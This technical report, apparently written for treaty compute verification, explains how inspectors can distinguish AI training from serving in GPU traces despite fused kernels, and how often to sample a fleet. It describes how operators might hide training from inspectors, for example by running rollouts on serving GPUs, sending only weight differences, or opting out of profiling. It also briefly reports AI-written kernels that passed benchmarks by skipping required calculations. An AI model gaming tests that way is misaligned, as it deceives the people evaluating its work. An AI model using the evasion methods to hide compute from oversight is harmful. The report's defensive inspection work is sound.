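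For now, forward-only training is a more realistic way to hide fine-tuning than the creation of a large model. *FZOO* (2025) reports that MeZO, an early zeroth-order method, often converged about 20 times more slowly than Adam on a small language model. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny language model from scratch, their largest run beat ordinary training on the same amount of data per step but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Forward-only training may also have side effects. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that evolution strategies made two small models forget more of their earlier abilities than GRPO did. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites later work in which the effects on other tasks varied with the benchmark and the length of the run.

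The fine-tuning runs so far are also small. If the 32 GPUs in the AIME experiment ran at the rate the draft treaty assumes for an H100, the run used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold for approval.

### Backward passes in permitted work

Researchers often run backward passes on models they don't intend to change. To find which words in a prompt influenced an answer, they can compute the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the inputs. To find which training examples led to a behavior, they can compute weight gradients for individual examples and compare them.

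The first kind of study needs the forward multiplications and the input gradients, but no weight gradients. Low-rank fine-tuning has the same large multiplications, so the inspector has to tell the two apart by the adapter arithmetic, which is less than 0.4% of the total. The second kind computes large weight gradients, which are the strongest single sign of training. An inspector who misclassifies either kind of study will probably call it training.

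The inspector should check whether anything uses the gradients to update the model. A capture of several complete cycles without an update is good evidence of research, as is an unchanged fingerprint. Neither is conclusive, because a site operator could save the gradients and apply them on another machine. The inspector should therefore also ask how much data the job writes to storage or sends over the network. A full set of gradients for the Llama takes up 141 GB in 16-bit numbers, while a study that compares examples can usually store a short summary of each gradient, or only the final scores.

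Even if a workload's purpose remains unclear, it may use too little computation to reach the draft treaty's thresholds. Computing the Llama's weight gradients for 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower threshold.

#### Models that update themselves while serving

Some models learn while serving requests. In Li and Ding's experiments, adding forward-only updates to background work on a shared server reduced the throughput of users' requests by only about 1%. Other designs use gradients, such as architectures with small weight matrices that the model adjusts while processing a text and resets before the next one.

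A trace of the gradient-based kind shows cache reads and sampling next to small weight gradients, so an inspector could conclude that the GPUs are serving or training, depending on which they noticed first. It helps to know how long the weight changes last. A change that disappears when the conversation ends works much like a key-value cache. If changes build up across many users' requests, the model is being trained, however slowly, and the inspector should add that computation to the total for the run.

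### Serving that supplies a training run

#### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Generating those outputs is purely a serving workload, so an inspector could correctly classify the computation as serving even though it contributes to training.

Writing training data with a model can take a lot of computation. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model whose first fine-tuning stage used about 217 billion tokens, mainly from two collections with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so if it wrote nearly all of this text, it used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The model being trained uses about 12 billion parameters per token, but training takes three times as much computation per parameter as generating text. One pass through the data therefore took almost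 the same amount of computation as writing it. An agreement that counts only training FLOP would miss about half of this computation.

INTELLECT-3 used public datasets, so most of the serving happened earlier and elsewhere and could not appear in any trace from its developers' GPUs.

To resolve such cases, the inspector needs to know where the outputs go. A public service returns them to many customers, while a data-producing job writes them to storage. The inspector can check this from counts of requests and bytes, without reading any text.

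Some distillation is easier to spot because the training job needs more than text. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the servers that run the teacher models return hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes for each token. The training job uses them to reconstruct the teachers' predictions. A hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 16 KB, while the token itself takes up a few bytes. A server that sends thousands of times more data than its text requires is probably not answering users.

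#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines serving and training in a single job:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, often 8 to 16 per prompt. Engineers call this phase the rollout.
2. Software or another model scores the answers.
3. A training step changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The job sends the new weights to the serving engines, and the cycle repeats.

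The rollout usually takes most of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how time was divided between the two phases in three jobs that ran both on the same GPUs. Other developers use separate GPUs for each phase. Reflection AI used 3.9 to 5.4 serving GPUs for each training GPU, INTELLECT-3's developers used 44 machines for serving and 16 for training, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a split of 32 and 32.

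| Job | How the phases share GPUs | Rollout | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2 | Same GPUs, by time | 87% | 10% |
| Moonlight | Same GPUs, by time | 84% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Same GPUs, by time | 63% | 31% |
| Beam | Separate GPUs | 80–84% | 16–20% |
| INTELLECT-3 | Separate GPUs | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen-CUA | Separate GPUs | 50% | 50% |

In the first three rows, sending out new weights takes up the remaining time. The split depends on the task and the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured a rollout share of 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model, rising to 58% with longer answers.

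If the rollout and training phases share GPUs, a short trace will probably show only serving. For Kimi-K2, ten short captures at independent random times would all miss the training phase about one time in three. If the phases run on separate GPUs, a trace of a rollout GPU won't show a backward pass, however long the trace is. In both cases, the likely mistake is to conclude that the job is only serving.

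An inspector who counts only the GPUs that run backward passes can greatly underestimate the size of a reinforcement learning run. Reflection AI pretrained its model (the initial training on general text) on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Its main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or 294,000 GPU-days. The inspector would count only roughly 46,000 to 60,000 GPU-days of that run and conclude that it was much smaller than pretraining, when it used more than twice as much GPU time.

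GPU time overstates the rollout's share of the arithmetic, though, because decode leaves the matrix units mostly idle. If a job generates each token once and trains on it once, the rollout accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP. The agreement would have to specify whether serving inside a training run counts, and in what unit to measure it.

#### Signs that a server belongs to a training run

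Even when a rollout GPU never trains, other evidence can connect it to a run that does:

- **Frequent new weights.** Qwen-CUA's 1,000 updates in about five days work out at one every seven minutes. INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes per update. A public service rarely changes its model that often.
- **Unusual outputs.** Reflection AI's engines record which experts of the mixture-of-experts model handled each token, so that the training GPUs can repeat those choices. Users have no need for this information.
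- **Shrinking batches.** If the job waits for every answer before training, the decode batches shrink until only a few long answers remain. Qin and colleagues found that this final stretch could take up nearly half of the rollout.
- **Large copies to the host.** In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every GPU alternates between serving and training. Before it trains, the software copies the key-value cache to the host's memory to make room. The optimizer's data stays on the host while the GPU serves, so a check of GPU memory during that phase would not find it.

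A site operator can also run rollouts on GPUs that are serving the public. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, *ROSE*, after finding that serving GPUs in their test used 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. ROSE keeps the public-facing model and the model being trained on the same GPU and gives users' requests priority. The training GPUs may be in another data center, connected by an ordinary network link. Since more than 95% of the weights don't change in a typical update, ROSE sends only the differences, which makes the transfers smaller and harder to notice.

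A declaration that these GPUs serve customers would be true but incomplete. For a full answer, the inspector has to ask which models are on each GPU, where new weights come from and who receives the outputs.

### What each verdict allows an inspector to ask

A trace shows what kind of computation ran, while agreements are about the purpose and amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, define the goal as keeping total training compute below an agreed threshold, and they note that future agreements may also have to cover inference or the training that follows pretraining. A rollout runs the same kind of computation as serving but is done for training, while a study of weight gradients runs the same kind of computation as training but for another purpose. The inspector should therefore use the trace to describe the computation and choose what to request next, rather than to decide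 whether the site operator has violated the agreement.

An inspector must be able to return a verdict of "undetermined", at least temporarily. Until the site operator answers the inspector's questions, the inspector can count those GPU-hours as unverified in Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, which may show that no further questions are needed.

| Verdict | What the trace shows | What the inspector can ask for next |
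| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Gradients for weights or adapters, and an update that uses them | The declaration or approval for the run; its start date, number of GPUs and tokens processed; a list of all servers that supply it with data |
| Serving | Decode steps with cache reads and sampling, and no gradients | The models on each GPU; who receives the outputs; how often the weights or adapters change, and where the new ones come from |
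| Undetermined: gradients but no update | Research, or training whose update happens later or elsewhere | A longer capture; fingerprints of the weights before and after; records of data sent to storage and other machines |
| Undetermined: losses but no decode | Grading of text, distillation, or forward-only training | Fingerprints that include adapters; what the job does with the losses; whether each text runs more than once |
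| Undetermined: forward passes only, in a short or partial trace | Prefill, or part of a training step | A capture that covers the job's longest cycle; traces from the other GPUs in the job |

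## Reading traces when compilers and fused kernels hide the operations

In the traces described so far, each matrix multiplication, collective and cache write has its own entry, usually with a helpful name. Much of the software that speeds up AI jobs merges these entries or gives them uninformative names. An inspector can still recognize most jobs, but has to rely less on names and more on the work the GPU did.

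### A kernel's name is only a label

A programmer or compiler chooses each kernel's name, which doesn't affect the code the GPU runs. The name can therefore be misleading, or accurate but just as unhelpful.

Even an accurate kernel name may not distinguish training from serving. *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build* (Yuan and Zhao, 2026) uses one generated kernel for the expert multiplications of a mixture-of-experts model in both training and decode. The two uses differ only in the numbers that mark where each expert's tokens begin and end. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes a library for sending tokens to experts that has a single high-throughput mode for both training and prefill.

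### How software hides the operations

#### torch.compile

PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, executing one operation at a time. `torch.compile` instead captures many operations as a graph, prepares separate forward and backward graphs if the job needs gradients, and generates faster code for each.

Hugging Face compiled its small example, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third, much as a linear layer adds a bias:

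| Part of the trace | Before compilation | After compilation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPU, wrapper entries | None | `Torch-Compiled Region: 0/0`, then `CompiledFxGraph` with an identifier for the graph |
| CPU, operations | `aten::matmul`, `aten::mm`, `aten::add` | `aten::addmm` |
| GPU, first entry | Multiplication kernel, `ampere_bf16_s16816gemm...` | Copy of the third matrix (32 MB, about 33 microseconds) |
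| GPU, second entry | Addition kernel | The same multiplication kernel, which now also does the addition |

The addition no longer has its own entry, but the multiplication still uses the same NVIDIA kernel.

The compiler often merges smaller operations into new Triton kernels. A kernel name such as `triton_poi_fused_add_relu_0` lists the merged operations but not the layer they came from. An inspector who searches for the backward operation `AddmmBackward0` may find nothing, because the compiled backward graph runs under a single entry, `CompiledFunctionBackward`.

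#### XLA on TPUs

XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, gives many trace entries names like `fusion.42`, where the number is arbitrary and can change with each compilation.

XLA can also keep notes that link each trace entry to the original program. In programs written with Google's framework JAX, the note for a backward operation usually contains `transpose(jvp`, which refers to how JAX computes gradients. An inspector should ask for TPU traces with these notes intact.

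#### CUDA graphs

*ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary serving engines use 280 to 448 kernels per decoded token on an H100. Even if an engine replays them as a CUDA graph, the GPU runs them separately, so a profiler with the right setting can show them all.

The operation names are harder to recover because PyTorch doesn't call its operations again when it replays a graph. The inspector can get the names from a trace of the job's start-up, when the program goes through the operations once to record the graph. The kernels in later replays should appear in the same order.

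#### Hand-written fused kernels

Engineers also write kernels that combine several operations. *SLAI T-Rex* compares traces of a training job before and after engineers introduced such kernels in seven parts of the model. The number of trace records for those parts fell from 84,160 to 35,264, and their total running time fell from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds.

Some signs of training remained. New kernels such as `SwiGluLimitBackwardV2` still have "backward" in their names, and the matching forward kernel ran 896 times and the backward kernel 448 times, the two-to-one ratio that recomputation produces. But the backward kernel also calculated one gradient that previously had its own entry.

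Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, fuse the weight gradient with the optimizer step. Their kernel works on one small tile of a weight matrix at a time:

1. It computes the gradient for that tile and keeps it in registers, the GPU's fastest memory.
2. It loads the tile's weights and Adam's two running averages.
3. It updates all three, writes them back and discards the gradient.

When a single kernel computes a weight matrix's gradient and applies the optimizer update, the full gradient never reaches main memory, and the trace has no separate optimizer step for that matrix. But the kernel still sums over the tokens and rewrites the weights, whereas a serving kernel would only read them. For the 8,192 by 28,672 matrix in the earlier example, it writes 1.4 GB of new weights and optimizer averages, stored as 16-bit numbers. If several GPUs hold copies of the model, they also still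 exchange gradients.

Other fusions affect the end of the training step. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes a training framework that AI agents built, lists one that combines gradient clipping, the Adam update and weight synchronization.

#### Whole-model kernels

A megakernel runs an entire pass through the model as one kernel. The kernels in *ForgeMegakernel* work like this:

1. The host turns the model into a list of instructions for each of the GPU's processors. An H100 has 132 processors.
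2. An interpreter inside the kernel carries out those instructions.
3. Counters in memory show which results are ready, so each processor waits only for the inputs it needs.
4. Shared buffers let a processor load data for its next instruction while it finishes the current one.

Hundreds of trace entries per token become one when the operations are fused into a single kernel. *MPK* (2025) presents a compiler that also puts communication between GPUs inside the kernel, so the collectives can disappear from the trace too.

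These kernels run inference. Published training kernels appear to fuse only parts of a step. For example, Yuan and Zhao describe UniEP, which puts a training job's expert multiplications and the communication around them into one kernel. A whole-model kernel is therefore more likely for now to be serving than training, but this may change.

### Honest site operators have good reasons to use opaque kernels

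Starting and finishing hundreds of small kernels takes time, especially when a server handles only a few requests at once. *MPK* reports up to 1.7 times lower latency than systems that run one kernel per operation. Li and colleagues had AI agents write 14 megakernels for models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. All 14 decoded faster than SGLang, averaging 1.21 times its speed. When training an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Kukreja and colleagues reduced peak memory from 62.0 GB to 48.4 GB and made each step 1.5 times as fast as with a basic AdamW optimizer.

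Researchers disagree about how much of a megakernel's speed comes from using one kernel. In *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that two earlier megakernels lacked a safeguard to ensure that one processor reads another's finished results. They added it, then rebuilt both megakernels as separate kernels that could start loading data early. For one, the separate kernels were 5.7% faster than the corrected megakernel but 3.4% slower than the original, which lacked the safeguard. For the other, the separate kernels were about as fast as the corrected megakernel.

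The best choice can also change with the number of requests. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) describes a serving engine that keeps two versions of some parts of the model and switches between them as the batch size changes. Because of this switching, an inspector could see two very different traces from an honest operator's service on the same day.

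AI-written kernels will add more unfamiliar names. Reported gains vary widely:

- In *AlphaLab* (2026), kernels by GPT-5.2 averaged 5.17 times the baseline's speed on 54 benchmark tasks.
- Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven models with one attempt per task. The best, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual test but only 0.88 times under a stricter one, with a faster baseline and hidden inputs. Some kernels had gained speed by skipping required calculations.
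- *Kernel Forge* (2026) found gains of up to 2.83 times on selected operations in real models. The largest were often on operations that took little of the total time, while the most time-consuming ones tended to have well-tuned kernels already.

The stricter test doesn't show that AI-written kernels are slow in practice. Li and colleagues' agents, which had about 48 rounds per kernel and measurements from a real GPU, beat a production engine. The *Kernel Forge* result suggests that many AI-written kernels will first appear around the large multiplications rather than replace them, which would leave the most useful signs of training visible.

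Honest operators have these reasons to use opaque kernels, so finding one justifies asking for more information but isn't evidence of cheating.

### What is lost and what survives

| Technique | Lost or harder to see | Survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `torch.compile` and XLA | Names of small operations, boundaries between layers | Large multiplications, collectives, the order of the phases |
| CUDA graphs | Operation names and input shapes; in some profilers, the individual kernels | The kernels' order and timing on the GPU |
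| Fused training kernels | Separate gradient and optimizer entries | The arithmetic, the writing of new weights, the exchange of gradients |
| Whole-model decode kernels | Everything inside the pass, possibly including collectives | The time per pass, the reading of weights, the writing of the key-value cache |

Whole-model kernels, or megakernels, write much less data to memory. Li and colleagues found that their megakernels and SGLang read the same amount of model data, but for one small model, SGLang wrote 67–168 MB per token and the megakernel wrote 2.3 MB. A megakernel can keep most intermediate results on the chip, but it still has to write the key-value cache to main memory for later passes.

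Even when a trace shows only one kernel per token, the kernel's duration can rule out some training work. Li and colleagues' kernel for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 5.6 milliseconds per token on an H100. The GPU can move at most 19 GB in that time, and reading the 16-bit weights uses about 16 GB of that. Storing a gradient for every weight would add 16 GB and raise the minimum time to 9.6 milliseconds. Kukreja and colleagues' method stores no gradients, but a full Adam update would still move about 96 GB and take at least 29 milliseconds. So one 5.6-millisecond kernel can't compute and store gradients for all the weights or update them all.

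A site operator could spread that work over several kernels, so the inspector should also compare the number of passes with the number of tokens the service produced. Low-rank fine-tuning is harder to rule out this way because its gradients are small.

A persistent kernel could also run many passes before it ends, leaving one long entry in the trace with no repeating pattern. If the kernel also handled its own communication, the trace would show little more than that the GPU was busy. To see the arithmetic and data movement, the inspector would need hardware counters, network records or a rerun traced in more detail.

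### Ways to recover the hidden operations

#### Compiler records

`torch.compile` saves its generated code on the host under the same identifier that appears in the trace, so an inspector can look up what an unfamiliar kernel computes. The files are in a temporary folder by default, so the site operator must agree to keep them. XLA can also save its compiled programs.

These records take almost no computing time to produce, but they reveal much of the model's structure. They also come from the site operator's own computers, so the inspector has to check them against something else.

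#### Rerunning a step without graphs or fusion

The inspector can choose a step and ask the site operator to repeat it in eager mode with a detailed trace. For many PyTorch jobs, this only requires changing settings. But engineers have to split a megakernel by hand, as Qiang and colleagues did when they divided each layer of a Llama model into five kernels. They required the internal results, cache entries and final scores to match the original within set tolerances. With ordinary CUDA graphs, the separate kernels took about 9% longer per step than the corrected megakernel, so the main burden is the engineers' time.

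Some jobs need more memory when they run without fusion. Kukreja and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a single H200, where the standard version of the same optimizer didn't fit in memory. To rerun that job without fusion, the site operator would need more GPUs or another way to save memory.

Matching final answers don't show that the two versions do the same work. Li and colleagues give the example of a faulty kernel that uses one request's position for every request in the batch but still gives correct answers whenever the prompts have equal lengths. The inspector should therefore use prompts of different lengths and compare the key-value cache in each layer.

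Even a complete match shows only that the fused kernel did the declared work, and the kernel may have done other work too. If the kernel is much slower than the unfused version, the site operator should explain the extra time. The cause may be poor programming. For example, when Li and colleagues gave an AI agent little guidance, its megakernels ran at 59–95% of SGLang's speed.

#### Rebuilding kernels from source

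The inspector can also compile the declared source code and compare the result with the binary the job loaded onto the GPU. A match links the kernel to code the inspector can read.

To check a kernel by recompiling its source code, the inspector needs the same compiler version, settings and target GPU that the site operator used. Even then, the inspector's build can differ from an honest operator's, because many compilers time several variants of a kernel on the machine and keep the fastest. The operator should therefore record which variant the compiler chose. Recompiling doesn't work for closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS, so the inspector would have to compare the binary with a copy obtained directly from NVIDIA.

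Inspectors should check the kernels in the running job, not just the framework's files. Yuan and Zhao add their kernels to SGLang and the training framework Megatron at start-up without changing the source code of either, so an inspector who checked only that code would miss them.

This method requires extensive access to the site operator's code and staff who understand it. The inspector also needs a reliable way to obtain the binary that actually ran.

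### Approved and forbidden kernels

An inspector could avoid repeating these checks by keeping a register of approved kernels, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each binary, and examining only kernels that aren't on it. The inspector would still have to review new kernels regularly. Each of Li and colleagues' megakernels is built for one model, batch size and text length, so a busy service might need many entries.

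The larger problem is that kernels approved for serving can also be used for training. In Yuan and Zhao's training system, the backward pass uses multiplications from the same generator as the forward pass, and ordinary PyTorch multiplications for the weight gradients. A serving site's register of approved kernels could contain all of these, so the inspector would still have to check the kernels' order and the dimensions of their inputs.

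A register may work better for whole-model decode kernels, because each does a much narrower job than a general multiplication kernel. But a kernel that contains an interpreter could behave differently if the host gave it different instructions, so the register should include the instruction list as well as the binary.

Scher and Thiergart estimated the feasibility of three related ideas:

| Idea | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
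| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors review the code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Chips run only approved GPU code | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips block training operations such as backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years, and possibly impossible |

"Medium" means the idea needs some new technology that a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. "Low" means a very difficult technical project or a particularly hard political one. The estimates assume strong political support, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

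Code review needs little new technology, but they warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code under review is the code that actually runs. Comparing binaries would help. For the approved list, they imagine an international authority that issues the exact GPU code for a use such as "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server". A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip could enforce the list.

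They are more doubtful about blocking backpropagation because it is mathematically similar to other operations. This is a strong objection for individual kernels. A weight gradient is a matrix multiplication, so a chip that checked each multiplication kernel separately would have to either block ordinary serving too or let the training continue.

Over a whole training step, the combination of weight gradients, gradient exchange and weight update is much more distinctive, and compilation and fusion don't remove this work. But to block training by detecting this combination, the chip would have to track data across many kernels and decide while the job was running. A mistake could stop a lawful service or a research project. An inspector who reads a trace afterward can examine the complete cycle and ask questions before deciding.

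The low rating therefore seems fair for blocking backpropagation, but inspectors may still be able to detect backpropagation. Even a perfect block would miss forward-only training. Scher and Thiergart separately propose monitoring changes to the weights in memory, which they rate as medium and less than three years away. This could catch both kinds of training if it also covered adapters.

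## Deciding when, where and how often to sample

An inspector has to decide which GPUs to trace and when, because ordinary tools can't trace all of them all the time. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that detailed profiling produces about 100 MB per second for each GPU. At that rate, a million GPUs would produce 100 TB per second. Companies with large fleets face the same problem when they look for slow jobs, and several have published their solutions.

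### How companies profile their own fleets

Google was the pioneer. Rus, Ren and Shi (2010), in *Google-Wide Profiling*, described a system that profiles Google's data centers continuously with negligible overhead.

Meta's *Strobelight* (2025) describes a service that runs on all the company's production hosts and manages 42 profilers, some for AI and GPUs. The default profilers run only at intervals. If engineers want 40,000 samples an hour from a service on 1,000 hosts, Strobelight starts with a low probability of profiling each host, checks the next day how many samples it got, and adjusts the probability. It picks the times at random because profiling at noon every day would hide how traffic varies. If it profiles one host less often than another, it gives that host's samples more weight so the totals stay comparable.

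An inspector could use weights in the same way. A large training run usually needs many GPUs with fast links between them, so the inspector might trace such clusters four times as often as others. Each of those traces would then get a quarter of the weight of other traces when the inspector estimates how GPU time is used across the fleet.

Meta also has a way to trace PyTorch training jobs without any change to the users' code. PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) explains the steps:

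1. When a job starts, PyTorch registers with Dynolog, a monitoring program on the host. An environment variable turns this on.
2. The job regularly asks Dynolog whether anyone wants a trace.
3. An engineer sends a command, which can reach thousands of servers at once.
4. The profiler records a fixed number of training iterations. It can count them because PyTorch's base optimizer class runs a small piece of code, called a hook, before and after each optimizer step.

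The hook marks only jobs that use PyTorch's optimizer class, so it can miss a training job that uses its own update code. An inspector therefore shouldn't take missing iteration marks as evidence of serving.

#### Recent systems for AI clusters

Newer systems record more detail or disturb the job less. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous profiling of training at Alibaba, and *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same at Tencent. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes on-demand profiling of Alibaba's language model services.

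| System | Scale | When it records | Reported slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SysOM-AI | Over 80,000 GPUs | Continuously | 0.33% at the default rate |
| ARGUS | Over 10,000 GPUs | Continuously | Under 2% |
| EROICA | About 100,000 GPUs | For 20 seconds when a training job slows down | None between captures |
| Herschel | Over 120 model variants | Usually for 30 seconds, on request | Under 7% per generated token during a capture |

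SysOM-AI records kernel timings, collectives and samples of CPU activity. A timer fires 99 times a second, and by default the system samples the CPU on a tenth of those firings. When Zheng and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with two GPUs, the default slowdown was no larger than the measurement noise, and sampling on every firing raised it to 1.72%. The full deployment produces about 400 TiB of data a day, or 5 GiB per GPU.

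ARGUS records every kernel but shrinks the data from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per GPU per training step. It groups the runs of each kernel by duration, then keeps the count, median and 99th percentile for each group. These summaries omit the kernels' order and input dimensions, so an inspector couldn't use them to identify a weight gradient. They could still show when a GPU's work changed, and ARGUS also stores full traces that engineers can open after seeing a change.

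Zhou and colleagues also tried running ordinary profilers continuously. The PyTorch profiler made each iteration 20–44% longer and eventually ran out of memory. With Nsight Systems, training produced invalid numbers at the tenth iteration on 8 GPUs and froze on 32 GPUs. An inspector who demanded continuous tracing with these tools could break a lawful job.

Unlike Nsight Systems, Herschel can attach to a service that is already running. With such a tool, an agreement might not have to require every job to start with a profiler attached, at least for the software and chips the tool supports.

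#### What doesn't carry over to inspection

All these systems are designed for users who want the profiler to work. SysOM-AI's jobs register with a program on the host, and EROICA's users import it into their training code. Users can also refuse to be profiled. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #60*, from a series on lessons learned at Google, says that major services turned off one profiler because it slowed them down too much. It suggests that letting applications adjust their sampling rate, or opt out, can be helpful.

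Under an agreement, a site operator that wanted to hide training would be the most likely to opt out of profiling. The inspector therefore needs a full list of GPUs from another source, and should count any GPU that returns no trace as unverified.

### How many captures find a training run

Suppose a fraction *f* of the fleet's GPU time goes to undeclared training. A short capture of a random GPU at a random moment misses it with probability 1 − *f*. If the captures are independent, *n* of them find it at least once with probability

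1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *f* = 1%, the inspector needs 299 captures to have a 95% chance. For small *f*, dividing 3 by *f* gives nearly the same answer. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a system that measures occasional kernels on many users' GPUs. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the system observed 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed them by 0.045% on average. But it relies on consenting users and on many of them running the same popular programs, whereas an inspector may be looking for one secret run.

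The size of the fleet affects the formula only through *f*. An H200 running at 40% of its peak does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million GPU-days. A million GPUs provide 100 million GPU-days in 100 days, so the run uses 2.9% of the fleet's time. The table shows how many captures are needed for a 95% chance of finding runs of different sizes in that fleet.

| Run (FLOP) | GPU-days | Share of GPU time | Captures if every one reveals training | If 43% do | If 10% do |
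| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 2.9% | 101 | 237 | 1,020 |
| 10^25 | 292,000 | 0.29% | 1,020 | 2,400 | 10,200 |
| 10^24 | 29,200 | 0.029% | 10,200 | 23,800 | 102,000 |
| 10^22 | 292 | 0.00029% | 1.0 million | 2.4 million | 10 million |

Only about a hundred captures are needed to find the largest run, while Herschel collected around 17,000 traces in six months, or more than 90 a day. Finding a run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 10,000 captures, which is still manageable if software reads most of them. Random captures across a million GPUs are a poor way to look for runs near the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

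A training run takes less GPU time when the operator uses the GPUs more efficiently, so finding it takes more captures. Shavit cautiously assumes that training uses a chip's full peak speed, which would raise the number of captures needed for the 10^26 run from 101 to 255.

The calculation works best for GPUs the operator has declared as serving, because any training there contradicts the declaration. On GPUs where smaller training runs are allowed, many captures will show training, and the inspector has to match each of those captures to a declared run.

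#### When some captures miss the training

The last two columns allow for captures that land on a GPU in the run but don't reveal the training. If each such capture independently reveals training with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the inspector needs about 1/*d* times as many captures. The 43% is the lowest detection rate that Rahman and Tajdari found for disguised training with coarse telemetry, and a full trace should usually do better. The 10% fits a reinforcement learning job with a short training phase, like Kimi-K2's.

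Misses tend to cluster in the same runs. If a disguise fools the trace reader every time, more captures of that run won't help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found this clustering in simulated power readings for a whole data center. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid 73% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so if misses were independent, almost every run would have been caught within a day. Instead, 13% of runs went undetected all day, and the test would have missed nearly all of those however long it ran. These runs had step frequencies at which the disguise worked especially well.

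An average detection rate of 43% could likewise mean that every run is visible 43% of the time, or that 43% of runs are always visible and the rest never are. In the second case, the chance of finding a hidden run can't exceed 43%. Before relying on the table, an inspector should test the reading method on many kinds of jobs and check the worst results as well as the average.

#### When the captures come from the same job or the same day

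The eight GPUs in a server usually run the same job, so although tracing all eight at once is convenient, the inspector learns little more about the rest of the fleet than from tracing one. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of samples by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number from each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the eight traces always match, *ρ* is 1, and 101 captures count as fewer than 13 independent ones. The chance of finding the 10^26 run then drops from 95% to 31%. Extra captures from the same job are useful later, when the inspector wants to know how large a suspicious run is.

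Captures can also miss a short run if they are clustered in time. If the operator used all million GPUs, the 10^26 run would take only 2.9 days. An inspector who made all the captures during one visit a week would have a 42% chance of visiting during the run, and no chance if the operator knew the schedule. One capture a day at a random time would be certain to fall within the run, because any 2.9-day period includes at least one full calendar day.

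If the run instead occupied 29,000 GPUs for 100 days, one capture a day would have a 50% chance of finding it within about 23 days. To have a 95% chance of finding it within ten days, the inspector would need about ten captures a day.

Several operators might also share a run. Shavit proposes treating all their chips as one fleet. If ten operators with a million GPUs each split the 10^26 run equally, it would take up 0.29% of each fleet's time. The inspector would need about 1,000 captures in total across the ten fleets, the same number needed to audit one fleet alone.

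Shavit also estimated the staff needed to physically inspect chips that log their own activity. To have a 90% chance of finding a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end, among ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Collecting a trace over a network should take much less labor than a physical inspection, but a trace can't show whether someone has tampered with the chip.

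#### What a clean result means

If *n* independent captures all show permitted work, the inspector can be 95% confident that undeclared training takes up less than about 3/*n* of GPU time. This assumes that any capture taken during undeclared training would reveal it. After 10,000 clean captures, the limit is 0.03% of GPU time. In the example fleet, that is 30,000 GPU-days, enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. The inspector can use this figure in Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting.

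### False alarms soon outnumber real runs

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 3% of serving captures as training, roughly in line with the 97% accuracy that Gargiulo and Kulp reached. Then 10,000 serving captures would produce 300 false alarms. If the fleet contained a hidden 10^24 FLOP training run, about three of the 10,000 captures would come from it, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

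Continuous monitoring makes this worse. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, monitoring a million GPUs would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but even one-hundredth of that rate would produce more than a thousand an hour.

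#### Use a different kind of evidence for the second check

The inspector needs a second, more detailed check for flagged GPUs. If this check wrongly confirms 1% of the 300 false alarms, a person can investigate the three that remain.

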